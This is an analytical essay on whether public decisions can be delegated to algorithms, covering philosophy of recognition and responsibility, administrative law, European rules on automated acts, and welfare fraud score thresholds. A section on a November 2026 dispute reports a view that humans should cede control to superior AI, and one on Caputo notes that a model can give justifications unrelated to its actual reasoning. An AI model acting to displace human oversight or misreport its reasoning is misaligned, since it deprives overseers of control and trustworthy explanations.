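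### Why ministers can answer for files they never see

This gap is harder to close given Engin and colleagues' own account of older government, in which a minister bore personal responsibility for every decision made under their authority, answered to parliament, and could lose office over it. The minister saw almost none of those decisions. A clerk was present for each one but did not answer to parliament. If the minister's absence did not make those decisions illegitimate, a defender of the core must explain what the clerk contributed.

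The clerk may have contributed by noticing unusual cases. This is a version of the capacity claim, which Engin and colleagues chose not to rely on, and a language model that reads the whole file can now notice many unusual cases too. The clerk also gave the claimant a named person to complain about. A public register of the officials who approved each algorithm and threshold could do this at least as well, because whoever set a threshold usually had more influence on the result than the clerk who applied it.

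A better answer is that the clerk could refuse. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) argues that a liberal state depends on officials who disagree with one another and can resist from within. A minister who wants to unlawfully cut off benefits to 100,000 people needs hundreds of clerks to cooperate, and any of them can object, resign or talk to a journalist. With an automated system, the minister may need only a few engineers. This reason would hold even if the algorithm made no mistakes and the minister answered fully to parliament, because parliament might learn of the cuts only after people had gone without food.

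But clerks can also obstruct lawful policies they dislike, or be harsh to claimants they look down on. The argument requires enough people in the process to make refusal effective, not necessarily one for every decision. It is most convincing for arrest, detention and deportation, where a government could do terrible things if it didn't need people to carry out its orders, and least convincing for calculating a tax credit.

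Cost also matters. Spending an hour on each of 100,000 decisions a year would take about 63 officials working 1,600 hours each. A country could probably afford that for bail or child protection. Spending an hour on each of ten million benefit payments a year would take 6,250 officials, and most of them would have nothing to decide.

Engin and colleagues do not always require presence. They describe a second, aggregate level of the core, which concerns patterns across many decisions. Removing a single social media post is unlikely to violate a fundamental right, but millions of removals can narrow what the public is able to discuss. They want an institution with the power to correct such patterns to monitor them continuously. In the case of care hours, a monitor who sees every result could find out in an afternoon that a formula is cutting hours mainly for people with one condition, which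 a nurse who sees one file at a time may never learn.

### Bearing the moral weight

The philosopher Christine Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), gives a reason for keeping humans in these decisions that does not depend on having someone to blame. She argues that a person sentenced to life in prison, or refused insurance coverage for life-saving treatment, deserves a decision from someone who appreciates what it will mean for that person's life. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight. It is part of what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, the respect we owe people because they are moral agents, whatever their merits. On this view, letting a machine decide the sentence would wrong the defendant even if a good judge would have chosen exactly the same one. A judge would also wrong the defendant by reporting the machine's answer without personally endorsing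 it.

Susienka thinks judges and citizens who hand over such decisions may also lose their sense of responsibility for their society and the habit of asking whether the law is right. A judge who must impose a harsh sentence on the person standing in court has to face that question.

This explains the clerk's case better than the chain of authorisation does, since a minister who never opens the file cannot recognise the person it concerns. It also narrows the principle. Susienka's main examples are judges and defendants, and doctors and patients, whose roles give them duties to one another. An official who settles a claim from a form, without meeting the claimant, has much less of a relationship to protect.

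Susienka considers the objection that the argument assumes AI systems are not moral agents. She replies that they can pursue goals but not take moral responsibility, and that even if they could, they would lack the obligations people have to one another as human beings. The point about obligations is more durable, because it does not depend on what future AI systems can do. She is less convincing when she says that probability "tells us nothing about any individual case". Human judgement also relies on past cases, and a doctor who knows that nine in ten patients with a given infection die without surgery knows something important about the next patient who has it.

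A more serious difficulty is that people in these roles often fail to bear the weight of their decisions. A judge with sixty bail hearings in a morning may barely look at the defendants. Susienka could consistently say that this judge also wrongs them, but then employing a person is not enough, and the state would have to give judges fewer cases. Her argument also assumes that the machine reaches the same conclusion as the expert, which isolates the value of recognition. When the conclusions differ, a defendant whom a thoughtful judge wrongly jails might well have preferred the machine, and her argument doesn't establish how much recognition to give up for accuracy.

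Susienka concludes that people should have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that the public should deliberate about which ones. She doubts that letting people override a machine would be enough, because they rarely do so and can become what the legal scholar Karen Yeung calls "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for a system they only partly control. If claimants could waive the right, those who cared more about accuracy could choose the algorithm, which the non-delegable core does not allow.

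### Opacity and the responsibility gap

An older argument for keeping people involved concerns understanding. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, John Danaher (2016) asked whether government by algorithm, or "algocracy", undermines the legitimacy of public decisions. He modelled his argument on David Estlund's case against rule by experts, which is that knowing better does not by itself give anyone the right to be obeyed. Danaher worried that algorithms might make good decisions by methods too opaque for citizens to understand or take part in. He considered resistance (keeping the algorithms out) and accommodation (finding ways for people to work alongside them), but expected both to fail, or to succeed only by risking other things we value about public decision-making.

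Mikhail Volkov (2025), a philosopher at the London School of Economics, replies in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* that opacity is not wrong in itself. When rulers hide their reasons, their rule is illegitimate because they breach duties they owe the public and violate the public's rights. Algorithms do not seem to have such duties in the relevant sense. Volkov concludes that the standards we use for human rulers do not apply to algorithms with the same force, and that critics need a new basis for calling rule by algorithm illegitimate.

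This is a strong objection to the idea that an algorithm, ruling by itself, would wrong people by being opaque. It matters less for existing governments, where a public body chooses the algorithm and keeps its own duty to explain. A department that cannot say why a formula cut someone's hours has failed in that duty, whether or not a formula can have duties. *Beyond transparency*, a paper on governments' use of machine learning, criticises two common ways of explaining decisions: opening up the system, and telling people what change in their circumstances would have changed the result. It argues that both leave citizens unhealthily dependent, and proposes explanations that help the public scrutinise power and assign responsibility.

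Opacity also affects blame. As Susienka notes, Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. He started from the idea that we hold people responsible for a machine only if they could know and control what it would do. A machine that keeps learning in use may do things that neither its maker nor its operator could have foreseen. If it harms someone as a result, blaming either of them seems unfair.

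The usual reply is that somebody chose to use an unpredictable machine. Employers often have to pay for their employees' mistakes, and in many places dog owners must pay for bites, even if they had no reason to expect them. Such rules are better at settling who must compensate the victim than who deserves moral blame. For public decisions this may be enough, because an official can be accountable without a guilty mind.

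Not every failure is a responsibility gap. The Arkansas formula produced each result from rules that people had written, not from anything it had learned. Officials could have studied those rules before using them, so there was no gap in Matthias's sense. Calling the failure a gap would excuse people who had failed to understand what they bought.

### What administrative law already allows

American lawyers have had a similar argument about administrative law, the rules that control government agencies. In *Law and Empathy in the Automated State*, the law professor Cary Coglianese (2023) argues that most of these rules can already accommodate automation. Agencies must give reasons, but courts have never demanded exhaustive ones. An official who fines a company for keeping perishable food too warm must show that the thermometer is accurate, but need not explain how it works. Coglianese thinks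 an agency could defend an algorithm the same way, by describing the algorithm's objective and showing that it meets that objective at least as well as the current process does.

He also thinks automation could serve the purposes of administrative law. Much of that law exists because officials may follow their own interests instead of the statute, and a program cannot be bribed. Because designers need a precise objective, legislatures might also have to say more clearly what they want.

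The comparison with a thermometer works when people agree on what is being measured. People who disagree about a fine still agree on what a degree is. They do not agree on how much care is enough, and testing a formula against nurses' past awards shows only whether it reproduces them. Legislators may also keep a statute vague because they could not agree on anything more specific, and a contractor will then have to decide the specifics.

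Coglianese thinks an automated state could lack empathy, and wants people to still be able to talk to an official and have their predicament acknowledged. Susienka would probably not accept this separation of listening from deciding. In practice, an official who can listen but not change anything may frustrate a claimant more than a website would.

Ryan Calo and Danielle Keats Citron argue in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021) that an agency weakens the case for its own existence when it buys a system it does not understand. Legislatures give agencies power because agencies have expertise and can respond flexibly to a complicated world, and such an agency gives up both advantages. In Arkansas, an automated system reduced an amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". The agency and its partners admitted in court that they had missed errors the claimants found, and that they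 often lacked the expertise to detect them. In Colorado, a benefits system applied more than 900 rules that had never gone through public consultation. One rule made caseworkers ask applicants whether they were beggars, though no law required the question.

Coglianese would condemn these systems too, since he defends only automation that agencies have tested and can justify. The two sides disagree partly about how often agencies will meet that condition, and Calo and Citron describe a poor record. But their argument does not support a non-delegable core. If an agency's legitimacy comes from its expertise, an accurate system that it understands should add to that legitimacy. For example, Coglianese describes how the US Veterans Administration adopted an AI system to predict which veterans were at high risk of suicide, because experienced psychiatrists were bad at predicting this. On Calo and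 Citron's reasoning, agencies exist to provide this kind of expertise.

Some of this disagreement arises because people use "legitimacy" to mean different things. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that critics of automated decisions, including Calo and Citron, use the word without engaging with the political philosophy about it. Calo and Citron mean the reasons for giving agencies power, while Engin and colleagues mean a chain that leads to an accountable person. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri means a widespread belief among people subject to power that the power is rightful. Abiri notes that a perfectly benevolent AI could still face a crisis of legitimacy in this sense. If the public came to trust algorithms more than officials, automated rule would become legitimate by Abiri's definition but not by Engin's.

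An agency often knows more about its field than the legislature that delegates to it, and may drift from the purpose it was given. Delegating to an advanced AI system raises a similar problem, so Nicholas Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks to administrative law for rules on delegating AI regulation to AI systems. The US Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be explicit when it delegates a question of major importance. Agencies have to consider public comments and give their true reasons for a decision, rather than plausible ones they thought of later. Under similar rules, an AI system could research and propose the level of risk at which a new model needs a full safety evaluation. Caputo suggests an accountable person might still have to accept or reject the proposal.

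These rules suit agencies partly because the people who run them care about their jobs, budgets and reputations. A court that rejects an agency's reasoning can expect the agency's staff to do better next time. An AI system has no career to protect, so any sanction has to fall on the people who deployed it. The rule requiring true reasons is also hard to enforce, because a model can write a convincing justification that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Caputo hopes that techniques for examining a model's internal workings will eventually reveal more than we can learn about human officials. That would make AI systems easier to check than people, but someone would still have to act on the findings.

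### The dispute of November 2026

In an Axios article of 25 November, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Madison Mills (2026) reported that executives at other AI companies were publicly resisting a view common inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Unnamed sources described this view as the belief that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI, meaning systems that far surpass human intelligence. Its supporters reason that if an AI system has proved better than people at preventing disasters, keeping people in control would be unreasonable and perhaps morally wrong. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often argued for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

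Mills quoted two rival executives on this point, neither of whom had named Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Amanda Castro (2026) reported in Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Altman also called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea".

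Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that he too called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea". He distinguished this from letting AI complete a task such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software, about which he had mixed views. He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Axios told Castro that it stood by its report.

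Amodei said in February that where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Mills notes that he also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. His reply did not address his earlier remarks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

All three men say that AI should not govern society, which leaves the question of what counts as governing. A self-driving car makes decisions with irreversible consequences, but it exercises no public authority, and the non-delegable core does not cover it. A bail decision looks more like a task, because it has a clear beginning and end and courts make many of them, but it can put someone in jail. Engin and colleagues would reserve it for a person, while Amodei's examples do not settle whether AI could make it.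 The argument from accuracy is strongest in life-critical cases, where a mistake is irreversible, but for public decisions irreversibility is one of the reasons Engin and colleagues rule out delegation.

A handover may also happen without anyone choosing it. Dean Ball, an executive at OpenAI, told a Harvard audience in October that the AI industry had a "silent consensus" that machines would replace people as the driving force in society. He said people shared it because they thought the outcome inevitable, not because they thought it good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) objected to Amodei's appeal to democratic processes because nobody had voted for companies to build machines that replace people. A rule about which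 decisions officials may delegate would not cover that choice, because no official had delegated it to the companies.

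## Laws that reserve discretion for officials

Engin and colleagues would mainly use the stakes of a decision to determine whether it needs a person. European legislators and courts have more often asked how much choice the law leaves to the official. Germany, France and Italy have drawn the line between human and automated decisions in different places.

In a hypothetical case, a café owner applies to put four tables outside. The law reads, "The authority may permit tables on the pavement if they leave pedestrians reasonable room to pass." The tables would leave 1.6 metres for pedestrians. Many patients at the clinic next door use wheelchairs, and two wheelchairs need about 1.8 metres to pass each other.

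### Germany's two conditions

Since January 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has let authorities issue some administrative acts fully automatically. An administrative act is a binding decision in an individual case, such as a permit or a demand for payment. Under the text given in Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, a legal provision must permit the automation, and the authority must have neither discretion (*Ermessen*) nor a margin of assessment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*).

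An authority has discretion when it may choose what to do once the legal conditions for acting are met. If a car is blocking a fire exit, the police may tow it or find the driver and tell them to move it. An authority has a margin of assessment in fields where the courts let it make the final decision on whether a condition is met. An examiner marking a law student's final paper has such a margin. A court will check that the examiner followed the procedure and read the whole answer, but it will not mark the paper again.

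Broadcasting fees are a typical case for automation because most households owe the same amount. Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* lets the regional broadcaster issue fee notices without an official, and repeats the condition that the decision must involve no discretion or margin of assessment.

The café application fails this test because of the word "may". Even if the tables left plenty of room, the authority could refuse them, perhaps because the street already has too many, so an official has to decide. If parliament changed "may" to "must", the discretion would be gone, and only the vague term "reasonable" would be left to interpret. The law could then probably let a machine decide what counts as reasonable room, because German courts normally review an authority's reading of a vague legal term in full, as if it had one correct application in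 each case. They accept a margin of assessment only in exceptional fields, such as examinations and the appraisal of civil servants.

Section 35a thus follows the division of work between authorities and courts, which does not reliably show how much judgement a decision takes. On Hart's account of open texture, whoever decides whether 1.6 metres is reasonable beside a clinic makes a choice, even if a judge can later replace it. In 2017 this hardly mattered, because software could not apply a word like "reasonable" until somebody turned it into numbers. Language models can apply it without that step, so the second condition now excludes fewer decisions than it seems to.

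### France and algorithms that revise their own rules

In 2018 the French parliament widened the range of cases in which an authority could base an individual decision solely on an algorithm. A group of senators asked France's constitutional court to strike the change down. They argued that authorities would give up their power to assess individual situations and, with self-learning algorithms, would not know which rules they had applied. They also argued that using algorithms that generate their own rules would transfer the power to make regulations, which the constitution gives to the prime minister, and that nobody could publish such rules in advance.

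The Conseil constitutionnel (2018) upheld the law in decision 2018-765 DC. It reasoned that the algorithm would only assess a person's situation under rules and criteria set beforehand by the controller, the body responsible for the processing. The authority still needed a legal basis and could apply only the law in force, so it had not given up any power to make regulations.

The Conseil then listed three conditions for relying on an algorithm alone:

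- The decision must state that the authority used an algorithm, and the person can ask for its main characteristics. If the authority cannot disclose how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, it may not rely on the algorithm alone.
- The person must be able to appeal to the administration, which has to decide the appeal without relying exclusively on the algorithm. A court can also demand the algorithm's characteristics.
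- The algorithm may not process sensitive data, including data on health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and trade union membership.

The Arkansas formula for care hours would fail the third condition, because it used people's diagnoses.

The Conseil dealt with self-learning systems separately. It held that the controller must stay in command of the algorithm and any changes to it, to be able to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm handled their case. If a system changes its own rules on Tuesday and refuses the café on Wednesday, an official who knows only Monday's rules cannot explain the refusal. The Conseil concluded that an authority may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the controller's checking and approval.

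This bar still permits some uses of machine learning. A city could let a system study complaints from pedestrians and propose a new minimum width, as long as an official approved the change before the system applied it. The Conseil's reasoning, however, applies more widely than the bar. A large neural network that stays fixed after training does not revise its own rules, yet officials may be unable to explain in detail why it refused a particular café. If the bar rests on the need to explain decisions, the city should not rely on that network alone either. A French court could reach this result without treating the network as self-revising, because the duty to explain covers every algorithm that an authority uses as the sole basis for a decision.

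In France, the word "may" does not prevent the city from using an algorithm to decide the café's case. The city could set criteria beforehand, such as a minimum width for each type of street, and let the algorithm apply them, with an official to hear the owner's appeal. It probably could not simply tell a language model to permit whatever is reasonable, because that would repeat the law's word without defining any criteria.

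### Italy's misplaced teachers

In 2015 the Italian parliament authorised a special national plan to hire teachers on permanent contracts, and the education ministry used an algorithm to match them with posts. A group of upper-secondary teachers on the ranking lists in Puglia received offers in lower-secondary schools, in subjects they had never taught and in distant provinces. A few weeks later, in the plan's next phase, teachers with lower scores got the subjects they wanted in their home provinces. The first group complained that nobody had given reasons for their offers and that they could not identify any official who had looked at their cases.

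The regional administrative tribunal for Lazio dismissed their claim in December 2016. They appealed to Italy's highest administrative court, the Consiglio di Stato. In August 2017 it ordered the ministry to reconsider them "beyond" the computer's automatic results, and to offer them local posts that suited their rank and experience. By the 2018–19 school year, all of them were teaching in upper-secondary schools. The Consiglio di Stato's final judgment, *Cons. Stato Sez. VI, Sent., (ud. 06/12/2018) 08-04-2019, n. 2270* (2019), found in their favour because it was impossible to understand how the algorithm had assigned the posts, which was enough to invalidate the procedure.

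The results also appeared to conflict with the 2015 law, which required the ministry to go through the provinces in the order each teacher had chosen. But the software may have worked as intended. The first phase filled existing vacancies, and the second filled extra posts that the plan had created. Higher-ranked teachers may have taken whatever was vacant anywhere in the country before new posts opened near home for lower-ranked teachers. If so, the harm would have come from the political choice to hire in two phases. The ministry did not disclose enough for anyone to tell whether the fault lay in the plan, the program or the data.

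The Lazio tribunal took a much stricter view in 2018, in a case about teachers whom the ministry had transferred in 2016. It ruled for the teachers partly because the ministry had carried out no administrative activity of its own and had left the whole operation to an algorithm that was still unknown. In the tribunal's view, computers may only be instruments in administrative procedures. Carloni discusses this as the question of "strict instrumentality" in *I principi della legalità algoritmica*. Under this rule, a computer could measure the pavement and look up past complaints about the café, but an official would have to decide.

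The ministry appealed, arguing that the algorithm only put its instructions into mathematical form. It lost again, but in Consiglio di Stato's *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019) the judges replaced the tribunal's reasoning with their own. They saw no reason in principle to limit algorithms to decisions without discretion. They also called for an unemotional approach and did not endorse the tribunal's references to Orwell. The ministry had wrongly assumed that the algorithm's operations matched the law, which it had to prove.

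The Consiglio di Stato drew on EU data-protection rules to set out three requirements. The first, knowability, gives people a right to know that an automated process concerns them and to receive meaningful information about its logic. An authority must be able to explain who wrote the algorithm, how they developed it, which priorities it follows and which data it treats as relevant. It must also translate the formula into a legal rule that people can read. Companies cannot claim confidentiality for such software, because they accept the need for transparency when they supply it for the exercise of public power.

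The second requirement, non-exclusivity, is that the process must include a human who can check, confirm or reject the automated decision. The third, non-discrimination, applies even to an algorithm that meets the other two. The controller should correct inaccurate data and prevent discriminatory effects, for example on the basis of health or ethnic origin. If a city trained a model on permits from years when officials ignored wheelchair users, it would have to correct for that before using the model on the café application.

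Non-exclusivity is hard to reconcile with the earlier ruling. In April 2019 the Consiglio di Stato said that an authority's use of procedures that lead directly to a final decision, without human intervention, generally deserves encouragement if the criteria are objective. In December it repeated this but also required a human contribution. The two statements are compatible if an official only needs the power to reject an output and does not have to approve each one. An algorithm would then be allowed to decide unless someone objects, but not to make decisions that no one can reject.

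### Exercising discretion when the program is written

In ruling 2270, the Consiglio di Stato also explained how an authority can automate a decision without giving discretion to a machine. Because a computer has no discretion, its program must contain a definite answer for every possible case, however improbable. The authority therefore has to exercise its discretion during the program's development, by weighing the competing interests in advance and by testing and updating the program. On this view, the algorithm is a general administrative rule that people have made and a machine applies.

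The argument is right that programming involves real choices. Suppose two teachers both want the only vacancy in Bari. If they don't get it, the higher-ranked teacher will go to Brindisi, about 110 kilometres away, and the lower-ranked one to Milan, at the far end of the country. A program that follows rank gives Bari to the higher-ranked teacher and sends the other to Milan, while one that minimises total distance gives Bari to the lower-ranked teacher and sends the other to Brindisi. Choosing between merit and hardship is a political judgement that whoever writes the program has to make, perhaps in a single line of code.

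The weakness is in the cases that nobody imagined. Engin and colleagues argue that a program's designers have not decided these cases. If a city fixes "reasonable room" at 1.5 metres and nobody thinks about clinics, the café gets its permit, but it would be odd to say that the city had weighed the patients' interests. The requirement to test and update helps only after someone notices the problem.

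The table compares an official who applies the word "reasonable" with a program that applies the 1.5-metre rule.

| Café | Official applying "reasonable" | Program requiring 1.5 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Broad avenue, 3 metres left | Grants | Grants |
| Ordinary street, 1.5 metres left | Depends on the official | Grants |
| Beside the clinic, 1.6 metres left | Probably refuses | Grants |
| Dead-end lane with few pedestrians, 1.4 metres left | Probably grants | Refuses |

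With the program, the second café's owner can predict the result with a tape measure before buying any furniture. Residents can also argue for 1.8 metres at a council meeting. The program's disadvantage shows in the last two cases. The city could add an exception for clinics, but then another case will come up, such as a new school for blind children, and no list of exceptions will ever be complete.

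Replacing discretion with fixed rules is therefore a way around a ban on automating discretion, but a German authority cannot do this alone. An authority that has discretion and fails to use it acts unlawfully, and its internal guidelines have to leave room for unusual cases. Only someone with the power to change the law can replace "may" with "must if 1.5 metres remain". Section 35a thus leaves the political choice to people who have to make it in public. The reasoning in ruling 2270 lets the administration make that choice while writing the software. If the administration leaves this to a contractor, the accountable officials may not notice that there was a choice. The requirement to disclose who wrote the program and what it prioritises reduces that risk, though in the teachers' cases it came too late to prevent the problem.

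A better rule might allow automation for ordinary cases and require an official whenever special circumstances could matter. German tax law already has such a rule. Taxpayers can explain anything unusual in a designated field on their return, and an entry there is a reason for an official to handle the case. This keeps most of the savings from automation and leaves the unusual facts to a person. But it relies on the applicant to report those facts. The café owner has no reason to mention the clinic, and the clinic's patients cannot do so because they do not fill in the form.

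### Reforms in 2025 and 2026

Italy has moved towards the Lazio tribunal's position. Law 132 of September 2025 allows public bodies to use AI only to support their decisions, and makes the person who takes each decision solely responsible for it. But the law concerns AI, so an ordinary program that applies fixed rules to a list of teachers may fall outside it and remain subject to the principles of 2019.

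Austrian law requires a person to approve each administrative decision, but this may change. Parlament Österreich's *Erläuterungen* explains a draft law from March 2026 that would create a legal basis for full automation and let people submit applications through a chatbot. The government followed the draft with a bill. The impact assessment in Bundeskanzleramt's *AVG-Novelle Digitale Verwaltung* (2026) states that no valid estimate of the potential savings was possible.

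Germany also plans to loosen its rule. According to the industry association Bitkom, the federal government's modernisation agenda of October 2025 includes a legal basis for fully automated administrative acts. On 4 December 2025 the federal and state governments agreed on the *Föderale Modernisierungsagenda*, a programme that would reverse the first condition of section 35a by the end of 2027, so that authorities could automate decisions unless a law forbade it. The programme does not mention the condition about discretion. The reform will mainly spare parliaments from passing separate provisions, like the one on broadcasting fees, if that condition stays. If the condition about discretion is removed too, a machine could decide the café application even though the law uses the word "may".

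Parliament has not made this change. In May 2026 the interior committee proposed amendments to the same act on matters such as email and electronic evidence, but none to section 35a (Deutscher Bundestag, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses*, 2026).

Another part of the joint programme would let permits take effect without a decision by an official or a computer. Unless a specific law provides otherwise, a permit would count as granted if the authority had not decided within three months of receiving the complete documents. For special uses of most public roads, which in Germany normally include putting out café tables, the three months would start when the application arrived, even if documents were missing. The governments had meant to introduce this stricter deadline by the end of June 2026. On 26 June the Bundesregierung (2026), the federal government, reported that the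 interior ministry was still discussing a draft with the states, and that it hoped to put a bill to the cabinet before the end of the year.

When an authority's silence counts as approval, the resulting permit is also an automated decision, because it takes effect without anyone weighing the case. The authority is not allowed to let a computer consider the café's tables, but under this plan it could approve them by not answering the application. This would spare the owner a wait, but nobody would have considered the interests of the clinic's patients.

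The governments also want to restrict the objection procedure, in which an authority has to review its decision before the person goes to court. From the end of 2027, this review would be required only where a statute expressly provides for it. In France, a decision may be automated only if, among other conditions, it is open to an administrative appeal that does not rest on the algorithm alone. Germany could make automation easier while removing the stage at which an official would most often discover the machine's errors.

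## Welfare fraud scores and the choice of threshold

Most European limits on automation concern decisions that bind someone, such as the refusal of a permit. A fraud score comes before such a decision. It helps a benefits agency choose which claims to check, and the official who checks them may find nothing wrong. But someone has to decide how high a score must be before an official investigates the claim, and that threshold determines how many honest people have to prove their claims are correct.

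In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) used an algorithm to flag housing benefit claims that might contain fraud or error. The Guardian reported in June 2024 that two-thirds of the claims flagged as high-risk over three years were legitimate, and that more than 200,000 people had wrongly faced investigation. Hatipoğlu gives 200,000 as the number of claims flagged, but the Guardian's figure was for people wrongly investigated. If they made up two-thirds of those flagged, the DWP must have flagged about 300,000 claims.

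A campaign group had obtained the data under freedom of information law. According to Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), the DWP had justified profiling every housing benefit claimant by citing a pilot in which two out of three high-risk cases were receiving the wrong amount. In practice, officials investigated four correct claims for every two incorrect ones, rather than the one expected from the pilot.

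### How the French score works

The Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (Cnaf), France's family benefits agency, has published much more about its score. Cnaf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) explains that its statisticians started with 12,000 files that inspectors had chosen at random and checked. Random selection matters because a model trained on files that officials found suspicious would partly reflect whom officials suspect. The statisticians then marked every file with an overpayment that totalled at least €600 and had lasted at least six months, which was about 18 percent of the files.

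They fitted a logistic regression, a formula that estimates the odds of such an overpayment. The odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not. The formula starts from a baseline *b* and multiplies it by a number *m* for each relevant circumstance:

odds = *b* × *m*₁ × *m*₂ × …

France now fills in most of the income figures on claimants' quarterly returns, which prevents some mistakes. Cnaf therefore uses different multipliers for the months before and after that change.

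| Circumstance | Multiplier before | Multiplier after |
|---|---|---|
| In-work benefit of more than €250 a month | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Child over 19 in the household | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Partner without a job | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Income of at least twice the minimum wage | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Legal guardian manages the claim | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Suppose a household has a 10 percent chance of a large overpayment, or odds of about 0.11. If it also received more than €250 a month of in-work benefit, the older multiplier would raise the odds to 0.3, a chance of about 23 percent.

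The formula predicts overpayments, which are often honest mistakes. In 2024 the score led to 166,000 checks, less than 1 percent of the total, and Cnaf classed only 7 percent of them as fraud. Most other checks were automatic comparisons of records, but the score accounted for 46 percent of the checks that inspectors made in person.

Cnaf chose to look for overpayments rather than underpayments, although underpayments made up a quarter of the money that all its checks corrected. Its reason was that 60 percent of overpayments remain uncorrected after two years, compared with 10 percent of underpayments. This is a sensible way to direct inspectors, but it also prioritizes money households owe the state over money the state owes them.

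The €600 figure has a weaker justification. According to Cnaf's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d'un groupe de travail du comité d'éthique* (2025), earlier statistics had not shown a better figure, and measuring the effect of an alternative such as €1,000 would have required building a new model, which was too much work. Cnaf therefore kept the 2018 figure. Benefits have risen with inflation since then, so the same €600 now covers more households and the policy has become stricter.

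A further threshold is the score that triggers an inspection. France has no fixed cut-off. Inspectors receive a list ranked from highest score to lowest, and the more checks they make, the further down they go. Cnaf expects to make more checks as pre-filled returns free up staff. A staffing decision that may look like ordinary management will therefore lower the threshold.

### The price of a lower threshold

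In an invented example, an agency has 100,000 claims, of which 3,000 are fraudulent. The agency can set a high or low threshold for the same fraud score.

| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Claims investigated | 3,000 | 20,000 |
| Frauds found | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| Frauds missed | 1,800 | 600 |
| Innocent people investigated | 1,800 | 17,600 |

With the low threshold, the agency catches 1,200 more frauds than with the high one, but it also investigates 15,800 more innocent people, about 13 for each extra fraud. The overall average at the low threshold is lower, about seven innocent people per fraud, because it includes the easy cases at the top of the list, which the agency would have caught with the high threshold anyway.

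Comparing costs and savings can settle part of the choice. The Guardian reported that the DWP had spent about £4.4 million on checks that saved nothing, or roughly £22 for each person wrongly investigated. Suppose an investigation costs the agency in the example £22 and each fraud it finds saves £1,000. The low threshold would then save an extra £1.2 million and cost an extra £374,000, a gain of £826,000. That is about £52 for each of the 15,800 extra innocent people investigated, so the low threshold is worthwhile only if an investigation does less than about £52 of harm to an innocent person.

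Researchers could measure some of that harm, such as the hours people spend finding documents or the number who give up benefits they are entitled to. But data can't determine whether the harm is acceptable, because people who agree on every figure in the table may still disagree about how to weigh a claimant's week of fear against taxpayers' money, or whether savings can justify false suspicion at all. An agency can report the fraud it detects in euros, as Cnaf did with €508.8 million for 2025, and this gives the financial benefits an advantage in the comparison over harms that are harder to count.

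If a more accurate score let the agency find the same 2,400 frauds by investigating only 10,000 claims, the low threshold would mean investigating about five innocent people for each extra fraud found. Some people who had rejected that threshold at 13 might accept it at five, but they would still be making the same kind of choice.

### Who bears the investigations

In Cnaf's random checks, 31 percent of single-parent families had a large, long-lasting overpayment, compared with 18 percent of all households. Single-parent families accounted for 27 percent of such overpayments, which implies that they made up about 16 percent of households. Yet they made up 49 percent of the households with the top 1 percent of scores under the model in use until the end of 2025. Ranking concentrates the burden of checks on them because the highest-scoring households have several risk factors at once. Being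 a single parent does not itself raise the score, but single parents more often have circumstances that do.

The threshold affects how heavily checks fall on single parents. Cnaf's ethics group estimated that single parents would make up about half of the households checked if inspectors covered the top 1 percent of scores, or 138,000 households, and 40 to 43 percent if they covered the top 5 percent, or 690,000. The lower threshold would reduce single parents' share of the checks but raise the number of single-parent families checked from about 69,000 to at least 276,000. Whether it is fairer depends on whether one judges fairness by that share or by the number of families checked.

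Removing sensitive variables does not prevent such effects. Cnaf excluded sex, nationality and address from the new model. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), a brief by the digital rights group and its fellow claimants, an internal Cnaf study still found that single mothers and households with a non-EU member were overrepresented among the top 5 percent of scores. Cnaf kept income in the model, since many benefits depend on it. It notes that the model selects households with no income less often than random selection would, because they have less to misreport than households with low and changeable earnings.

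In October 2024, 15 organisations challenged the algorithm before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. French law prohibits discrimination on grounds including economic vulnerability. Cnaf argues that it needs facts such as income and family situation anyway to calculate benefits. The claimants reply that using someone's income to calculate a benefit does not treat them worse than others, but using it to single them out for inspection does. They are right that the two uses differ, but the law allows unequal treatment if it serves a legitimate aim by necessary and appropriate means. Much therefore depends on how many more overpayments Cnaf would find with the score than with a simpler method. Cnaf plans to compare the new score with random selection and with checking the households that receive the most money, but only after it starts using the score.

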